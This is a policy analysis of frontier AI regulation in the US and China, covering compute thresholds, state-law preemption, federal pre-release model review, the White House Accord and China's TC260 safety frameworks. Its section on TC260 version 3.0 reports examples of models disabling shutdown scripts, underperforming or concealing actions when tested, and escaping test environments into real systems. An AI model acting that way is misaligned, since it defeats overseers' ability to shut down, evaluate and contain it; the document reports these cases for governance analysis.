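Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

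| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical large model | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 20% above |
| The same model with less training | 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 4% below |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | About one thirty-fourth |

The first two models would probably be almost equally capable, yet only the first is a frontier model on this estimate. The second would soon cross the threshold, though, because both states also count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Another 5 × 10²⁴ operations of such training would be enough.

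Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in 2025, is far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With 32 billion active parameters, it would have needed more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, over 30 times as many as Moonshot used.

The formula is less helpful for models trained by distillation, in which a large model generates training material for a small one. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention the compute that went into the large model. An earlier version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models, with a lower cost threshold. CSIS suggests that lawmakers removed this provision because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models, which the word "distilled" would not cover. That objection to the wording is reasonable, but the final law covers neither distilled models nor small, powerful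 models made in other ways.

### Whether compute is a fair stand-in for capability

Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a small model might be dangerous too, and Kimi K2 supports his objection. Smith and colleagues report that, according to the European Commission, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 therefore took at least three times as much compute to train as Kimi K2, yet Kimi K2 is much better at writing software. Better data and more efficient designs let developers get more out of each operation every year, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models.

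SB 53 is even less likely to cover the specialised models that Newsom mentioned. The law applies only to general-purpose foundation models, so it might not cover a model built only to design proteins, however large.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is meant to determine which companies must look for danger, not to measure the danger itself. Those companies then test for actual capabilities under their frameworks. The threshold therefore needs to be simple and known in advance. A company can calculate how much compute it will use before it starts training, but it can test a model's ability to attack computer networks only once the model exists. The federal review of new models uses such a test, so a developer can't know at the planning stage whether its model will qualify.

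A high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Among models from the same period, more compute generally brings more capability, so the threshold should catch many of the models that first reach a new level of capability. But it can miss a model that another developer trains to the same level a year later with a fraction of the compute, and that model may also be available for anyone to download.

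Lawmakers can change California's threshold, but they would have to pass another law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. California has no power to designate a model below its threshold, as the EU's AI Office can. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose rules for smaller developers, but the final law left out that provision.

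Outsiders also cannot easily check which models exceed the threshold. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because leading companies rarely publish their training compute and Epoch has to estimate it. The three models do not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed the White House in April 2026. Mythos may have used less compute than the threshold, or outsiders may have been unable to tell. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to state a model's training compute, so the public has no direct way to find out. Requiring the reports to include that figure would be an easy improvement.

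### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawmakers could also choose which companies to regulate instead of setting a numerical threshold for models. A company's staff decide how to secure model weights, when to stop training and what a model may do inside the company, and those decisions affect all of its models. A company is also easier to identify than a model that changes every few weeks. For example, a law might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research in a year, however efficiently it trains each model.

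DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, reportedly cost only about $6 million, but CSIS points out that the experiments that led to it cost far more. Michigan's H.B. 4668 tries to account for such spending. It would apply to a developer that spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous twelve months and more than $5 million on compute for a single model. A rule like that could cover an efficient model from a rich laboratory, although a foreign laboratory might not share its financial records with Michigan officials.

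SB 53 and the RAISE Act already use a company's revenue as a criterion, but revenue is a poor choice. A laboratory that raises billions of dollars from investors and sells almost nothing is exempt from the framework requirement, even if it trains the largest model in the world. Research spending would be a better measure because it is close to what the laws are meant to regulate.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, combines the two approaches. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its basic tier covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. Two higher tiers depend on the company's revenue and on its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

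| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual outside audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The lower revenue requirement would cover more of the well-funded laboratories that sell little. But because the tiers build on the 10²⁶ definition, a company could spend $2 billion on AI and avoid every tier by keeping each model below 10²⁶. The bill would also let officials raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Officials should be able to lower them, because AI needs less compute each year to do the same thing.

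A spending test would wrongly cover a company that spends heavily on mediocre models, and miss a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model for hacking. The first error is fairly minor, since a company with weak models has few dangers to assess. The second is serious, and neither company-based rules nor compute thresholds solve it.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

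Opponents of state AI laws want Congress to replace them with one national standard, or with none. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces how the Trump administration then tried other ways to block state laws.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

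None of these steps repealed a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do so. By the end of November 2026, no court had settled the question, and SB 53 remained in force.

Political pressure has been more effective than legal pressure. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill that died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later ousted a sitting state senator and is about to join the senate, so the letter may only have delayed the bill.

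Only Congress can clearly override the state laws, and its members have become more specific about what they would override. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, presented a draft that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years but not state laws on the use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) argued against conceding too much. He judged the safety rules in another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best yet at the federal level, but thought the whole bill was harmful as written because it would override state laws so broadly.

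Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

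In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors argue that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. State rules for frontier models differ little so far, since California and New York use the same definitions and nearly the same frameworks. A better argument for the bill is that it is stronger than either law. A developer that breaks the transparency, reporting or audit rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, and the bill counts the theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeys could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No state official can issue such an order under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If the bill keeps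 these provisions, states would give up a role in three areas in return for considerably more federal oversight.

The House has been slow to act on AI bills of any kind. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats won the House in November's elections and will control it from January 2027. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones.

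A federal floor would remove much of the objection to the bill, but courts would have to decide which state laws counted as more protective. If Congress set a one-week deadline for incident reports, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand and California's 15-day deadline would not. The outcome is less clear for a state law with a shorter deadline than the federal one but a narrower definition of an incident. A court could compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole, and a developer might not know which deadline applied until the court ruled.

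## US federal review of new frontier models

The Trump administration came to office opposed to regulating AI, but at the end of June 2026 OpenAI was waiting for the administration's approval to release a new model widely. No law required OpenAI to wait. Federal review of frontier models depends on an executive order, a framework the White House chose not to publish, and promises from six companies.

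### Why the White House began reviewing models

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find very complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It matters who gets such a model first, because a bank and a criminal can both use it to find the flaws in the bank's network.

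By early May, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models, but not the power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was working on a separate plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

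On May 21, Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the order because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The version he signed on June 2 cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

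The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, sees the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with security risks it could not ignore. That seems right and probably explains the order's narrow scope. Officials who would have rejected a general safety review of AI could accept one that protects American networks from hackers.

### What the executive order sets up

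Most of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending computers. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms the ones it finds and helps distribute patches. CISA also had to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

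Section 3 of the White House order deals with the models themselves. A model with sufficiently advanced "cyber capabilities" is a "covered frontier model", and the work of finding and reviewing such models is divided like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Design the cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting the White House and the Commerce Department |
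| Decide where the threshold lies | The director of the NSA, after consulting CISA and White House advisers |
| Ask whether a model is covered, and provide access to it | The developer, if it chooses to |
| Select the "trusted partners" who get early access | The developer and the government together |

The benchmark is classified. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is over the threshold but not where the threshold is.

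Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. A developer that offers only three days is still within the order's terms. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, points out that the total delay before public release can therefore be longer than 30 days.

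The partner phase is meant to help defenders. An electricity company with early access could search its own systems for flaws and fix them before attackers have the same tool. But a month or so is a short time to find each flaw, write a patch and get every affected organisation to install it.

The order does not require developers to contact the government, sets no standard that a model must pass, and gives officials no power to demand changes to a model or stop its release. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

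### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened in the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, before the voluntary framework was ready. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models.

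OpenAI started the preview on June 26. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said that the government had asked for the limited release and knew which partners were taking part. Altman called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that all three versions of the model would go on general release on July 9, and Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had lifted its restrictions. The delay lasted thirteen days.

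CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Microsoft signed a deliberately broader agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute on the same day.

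The June order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, and leaves the decision on which models are covered to the NSA. But CAISI already had testers and agreements with the companies, so it tested GPT-5.6 when the model arrived. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, CAISI also tested the safety filter that Anthropic added before one of its withdrawn models returned.

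CAISI can neither require a company to hand over a model nor stop a release. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question what the agency does. She objects to oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official announced that they had met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order keeps the benchmark secret but does not classify the framework, so many observers expected to read it. The official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

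Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on White House meetings with companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day describes these features:

- A covered frontier model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
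- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are out.

At the meetings, officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The order lets developers ask about models earlier, while they are still under development, but the review seems likely to come after most of the important decisions about training.

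The framework's reported definition may be broader than the order's, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which a cyber benchmark does not measure. It is also narrower, because it excludes models with open weights, which the order does not. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, according to *SCOOP*, Mitchell's (2026) report for the Daily Signal.

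The exemption for open models matters less while they are worse at hacking than the best closed models, because defenders will have had time with a stronger tool by the time an open model catches up. It would become a serious gap if an American company released the best hacking model of its day with open weights, because a company can restrict access to a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

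The secrecy around the framework is harder to defend. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry fear firms left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review because they don't know enough about it. On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some details may need to stay confidential, but argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it while working on its own rules. The signatories include the progressive group Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree about regulation.

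China's system is more open in this respect. A Chinese company can look up how many questions are in its chatbot's test and what score it needs to pass, while an American developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

### Whether the review is a licence in practice

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. He made the case at length for the think tank, then raised the issue in the legal publication Lawfare in October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

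Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence. The June order disclaimed licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. After seeing this, OpenAI agreed to a limited release and waited for approval. The government then finished a framework but would not publish it. In Conner's view, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, all without a law from Congress.

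After Anthropic's model Fable 5 became available again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Steptoe reports that Anthropic also agreed to coordinate future launches with the government.

People with different politics share Conner's view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had reached a similar conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the president's strategy (Axios, *AI access fight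 divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

Section 3(c) of the White House's order rules out mandatory licensing, but the clause limits only what section 3 authorises. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export control law, so it did not contradict the clause. Its action still showed every developer what could happen outside the voluntary process, and a company has to take that into account when deciding whether to volunteer.

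Still, an activity that requires a licence is normally illegal without one, and releasing an unreviewed model is legal. The public evidence also comes mainly from two companies over a few weeks. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including that the federal government is an important customer, as Fenwick mentions. Conner has shown that in the summer of 2026 the government could control releases when it wanted to. It is much less clear whether it does so routinely, because the reviews are secret.

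This arrangement may be worse for developers than licensing, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The June order has no appeal procedure, and under section 5 it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Conner's main worry is abuse. In his hypothetical examples, officials secretly choose one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's goes on sale. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress give the executive an explicit but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. That would be better than the present arrangement, because the government may need to act quickly against a dangerous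 model and a company should be able to make it explain why.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The White House's later statement lists xAI as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from several of the signatory companies broke into real systems during tests.

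Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
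2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees the people who run and check the controls, and receives their reports.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. On the same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord does state that it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law over time.

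The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

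| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

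These dates make it easier to check whether companies keep their promises, such as hiring an auditor by New Year. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company also has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards for the auditor to examine.

The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended" under the accord. The company decides what it intends, so weak controls that work as designed could pass. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might solve this problem if the standards are demanding and public.

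Even so, the accord includes outside audits and board oversight, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires. SB 53 could also give the accord's promises some legal force, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company does not have to include annual outside audits in its framework, but if it did, it would risk a penalty for skipping one.

A bill for mandatory reviews did not pass the Senate on the day of the signing. The Senate can pass a bill without a vote if nobody objects, but one senator objected. That objection is little evidence of how many senators would vote for mandatory reviews, but it left the voluntary accord as the day's only result.

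### How far the focus is on cyberattack

Taken literally, the June order defines covered frontier models by their hacking ability, whether or not they are general-purpose. A model trained only to break into computer networks could be covered. A general-purpose model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking.

In practice, the order will mostly apply to general-purpose models, because the skills that make a model good at finding software flaws, such as reading large amounts of code and planning many steps ahead, also make it useful for ordinary work. A review also affects all of a model's uses. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, people who wanted it for drafting contracts or checking spreadsheets had to wait too.

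The narrow trigger has more effect on what reviewers look for. A cyber benchmark doesn't measure a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses or its tendency to deceive its supervisors. CAISI's agreements and the framework's vague reference to national security allow other tests, but the order doesn't require any. The accord covers more dangers, including biological and chemical threats and poor alignment, but lets the companies run the controls and choose the auditors. Under the published arrangements, the federal government itself plans to measure hacking ability but leaves the other dangers largely to the companies.

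China's filing test, with its focus on content, has almost the opposite gap.

There are good reasons to start with hacking. Mythos had already found thousands of real flaws, the NSA has experts who can judge such a model, and testers can measure success fairly directly by checking whether a model can break into a piece of software. The dangers of biological weapons and loss of control are harder to test safely. But the next model that alarms the White House may not be good at hacking, and the order gives officials no benchmark for identifying such a model. Officials could add a biology benchmark to the same process without waiting for Congress, because a voluntary review needs no new legal power.

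## China's guidance and draft laws on frontier risks

China's filing test deals mostly with content, but Chinese officials have also written about models that hack, deceive their testers or resist being shut down. Most of this writing is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, but TC260 also writes the standards that regulators apply, and some of the framework's ideas move into those standards.

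### Three versions in three years

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divided AI risks into those from the technology itself and those from its use. Many were familiar, such as bias, data leaks and false content, but the framework also included the risk that AI might someday acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that this was the country's first such framework and that its treatment of frontier risks was substantial.

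Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that it has much more on open models, jobs and catastrophic risks than the first version. TC260 wrote that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed keeping sensitive material about such weapons out of training data, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It proposed a much weaker remedy for open models, calling for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to those built on it. This would do little to stop criminals from training malicious models.

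Version 2.0 also added a principle about preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, according to China Daily.

TC260 published version 3.0 on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The law scholar Wen Yuheng explained the main change in a state television interview carried in Hangzhou Net's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026). Wen said that large models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025, so the new version concentrates on AI agents, whose actions can have effects in the physical world.

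### Frontier models in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists behaviour that "departs from expectations" among the risks of models themselves. To finish a task, a model might take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, or get around safeguards. It might even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text gives examples from industry reports, without naming any model or company:

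- Some models received an instruction to shut down and kept working, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better result.
- Some models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last example closely resembles the incidents at American companies that came before the White House Accord.

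In the preface, on the first page of the official document, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps produce the next. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process could exceed human foresight and control, but proposes no limit on work on self-improving AI.

Version 3.0 criticizes both open and closed models. With an open model, others can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. With a closed model, the company alone designs the safeguards, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. Both criticisms are fair, but the first is more serious because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a regulator could order a company to open its safeguards to an auditor.

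TC260 lists the risks of agents separately. An agent might have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its goal, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on false information in its memory. An appendix on managing agents' risks is nine pages long in the Chinese text, three times the length of the appendix on risk grading. TC260 also describes agents that start attacking other computers while pursuing a legitimate task, and says a severe case could cause widespread incidents without warning.

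The framework uses "safety" very broadly. Its list of risks includes other countries' export controls on chips and software, as a risk to China's supply chain. The general principles describe innovation as the "first priority" but also call for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

It is hard to tell how worried Chinese policymakers are about loss of control. A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reports that the country's AI regulator flagged the risk in September, along with the combination of AI and biology. But according to an earlier issue, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The text of 3.0 fits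 that description because it treats even a model that resists shutdown as a problem for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and doesn't suggest that developers should stop building more capable models.

### Grading risk by setting, intelligence and scale

The framework also includes a method for grading AI by risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that version 2.0 introduced the method, with five risk levels. Version 3.0 keeps three factors for grading: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. Safeguards should match the grade.

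For example, a poetry app and an assistant in a power station's control room might use the same language model. The poetry app would get a low grade because its mistakes do little harm. The assistant would get a much higher one, even with only ten users, because a bad instruction could cut off a city's electricity. If the poetry app grew to 300 million users, its grade might also rise.

California's and New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations treats the model the same way in both products.

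| | Risk grading | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it sorts | Mainly applications | Models |
| What counts | Setting, intelligence and scale of use | Operations used in training |
| When a company can work it out | When it plans a particular use | Before training starts |
| What it can easily miss | A powerful model with few users | A dangerous model that took little compute |

Grading works better for ordinary harms, which depend heavily on where people use a system, than for frontier models. A new model that only fifty engineers use inside a laboratory would score low on scale and probably on setting, so its grade would depend almost entirely on its intelligence, which is the hardest factor to measure. Two assessors could easily disagree about how intelligent a model is, but they would get the same total if they counted the operations in its training records.

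China has considered an approach closer to the American one. Version 1.0 of the framework proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a certain threshold, as well as systems in particular industries. TC260 did not give a number for the threshold, and the later grading method took a different approach. A compute threshold might also have been unattractive because Chinese developers often get good results from relatively little compute, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.

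### How guidance becomes a standard

Version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, but Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise a company. This gives companies that expect an inspection a reason to read it, so the framework can influence them before it becomes anything stricter.

TC260's standards are the more formal type of guidance. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that standards for labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. China Briefing describes a draft on the security of AI applications that sorts them by setting, level of intelligence and task, including content generation, decision support and autonomous control.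 The draft is for companies that develop or operate applications, so little of it would apply to a developer with a new model but no application.

A regulator can give a standard practical force by relying on it, as the CAC does with GB/T 45654-2025 when it reviews filings. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance.

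It is plausible that guidance on labelling leads to enforceable rules, but the evidence is weaker for guidance on frontier risks. When TC260 replaced its 2024 filing requirements with GB/T 45654-2025, it removed the passage about AI that deceives humans or copies itself, while giving such risks more space in its frameworks. So far, ideas about content have become enforceable rules more easily than ideas about dangerous capabilities, probably because the CAC has regulated content for years and already knows how to check it.

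The industry ministry has also had its own AI safety benchmark since July 2026. A benchmark can show which models are safer, but a company can still release a less safe one unless a regulator or customer requires a minimum score.

### Small changes to the law

The only statutory change so far is a short clause on AI that China's legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. AI Safety in China read the addition as a sign of continued attention from policymakers. The clause took effect on January 1, 2026. It says the state supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, develops ethical rules, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives companies no new duties and sets no penalties. It mainly helps regulators, who can now cite a national law when they write more detailed rules on AI risk.

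Legal scholars have proposed much more. Two drafts from 2024 show how differently a general AI law could treat foundation models:

- The Model AI Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a "negative list". A company would need a permit to develop or provide anything on the list, and officials would decide what to include by its importance and the harm it could cause. A foundation model would need a permit if the list covered it, whatever its size.
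- A draft by a group around Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, would create a category of "critical AI" with stricter duties. It would include foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use.

Zhang's group came closer to California's approach, though its draft did not set the levels and counted users as well as operations. The Academy's list would be more flexible, because officials could add a small model that was unusually good at designing viruses. It would also give them wide discretion, and a developer might not know whether it needed a permit until the list came out. Unlike the filing system, either draft would apply to some models before a public launch. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered a further round of expert drafts on the question.

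China's legislature has not adopted any of these draft laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. The reasons are partly the speed of AI development and partly economic. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, and hopes that standards and model evaluations will provide guardrails without burdensome regulation.

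The existing system also works well enough for the regulators. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates, without new legislation. A ministry can revise a standard or a set of measures by itself, while a general law would reopen the arguments about who regulates AI and how strictly.

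These are good reasons to avoid one enormous statute, but they don't explain why China has no short law on the most capable models, which could leave technical details to standards in the same way. In November 2026, the Chinese authorities announced plans for standards and legislation that would cover AI from development to deployment, which might fill part of that gap. Covering development would matter because China's rules on generative AI currently begin when a company prepares to serve the public. If the new texts only repeat the existing duties on training data, they will change little for unreleased models.

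### What Chinese developers do voluntarily

In December 2024, Chinese companies (17, according to Longterm Wiki) signed AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance. Like the American pledges, the commitments carry no legal penalty. Three companies have since taken steps that are more informative because they affected particular models.

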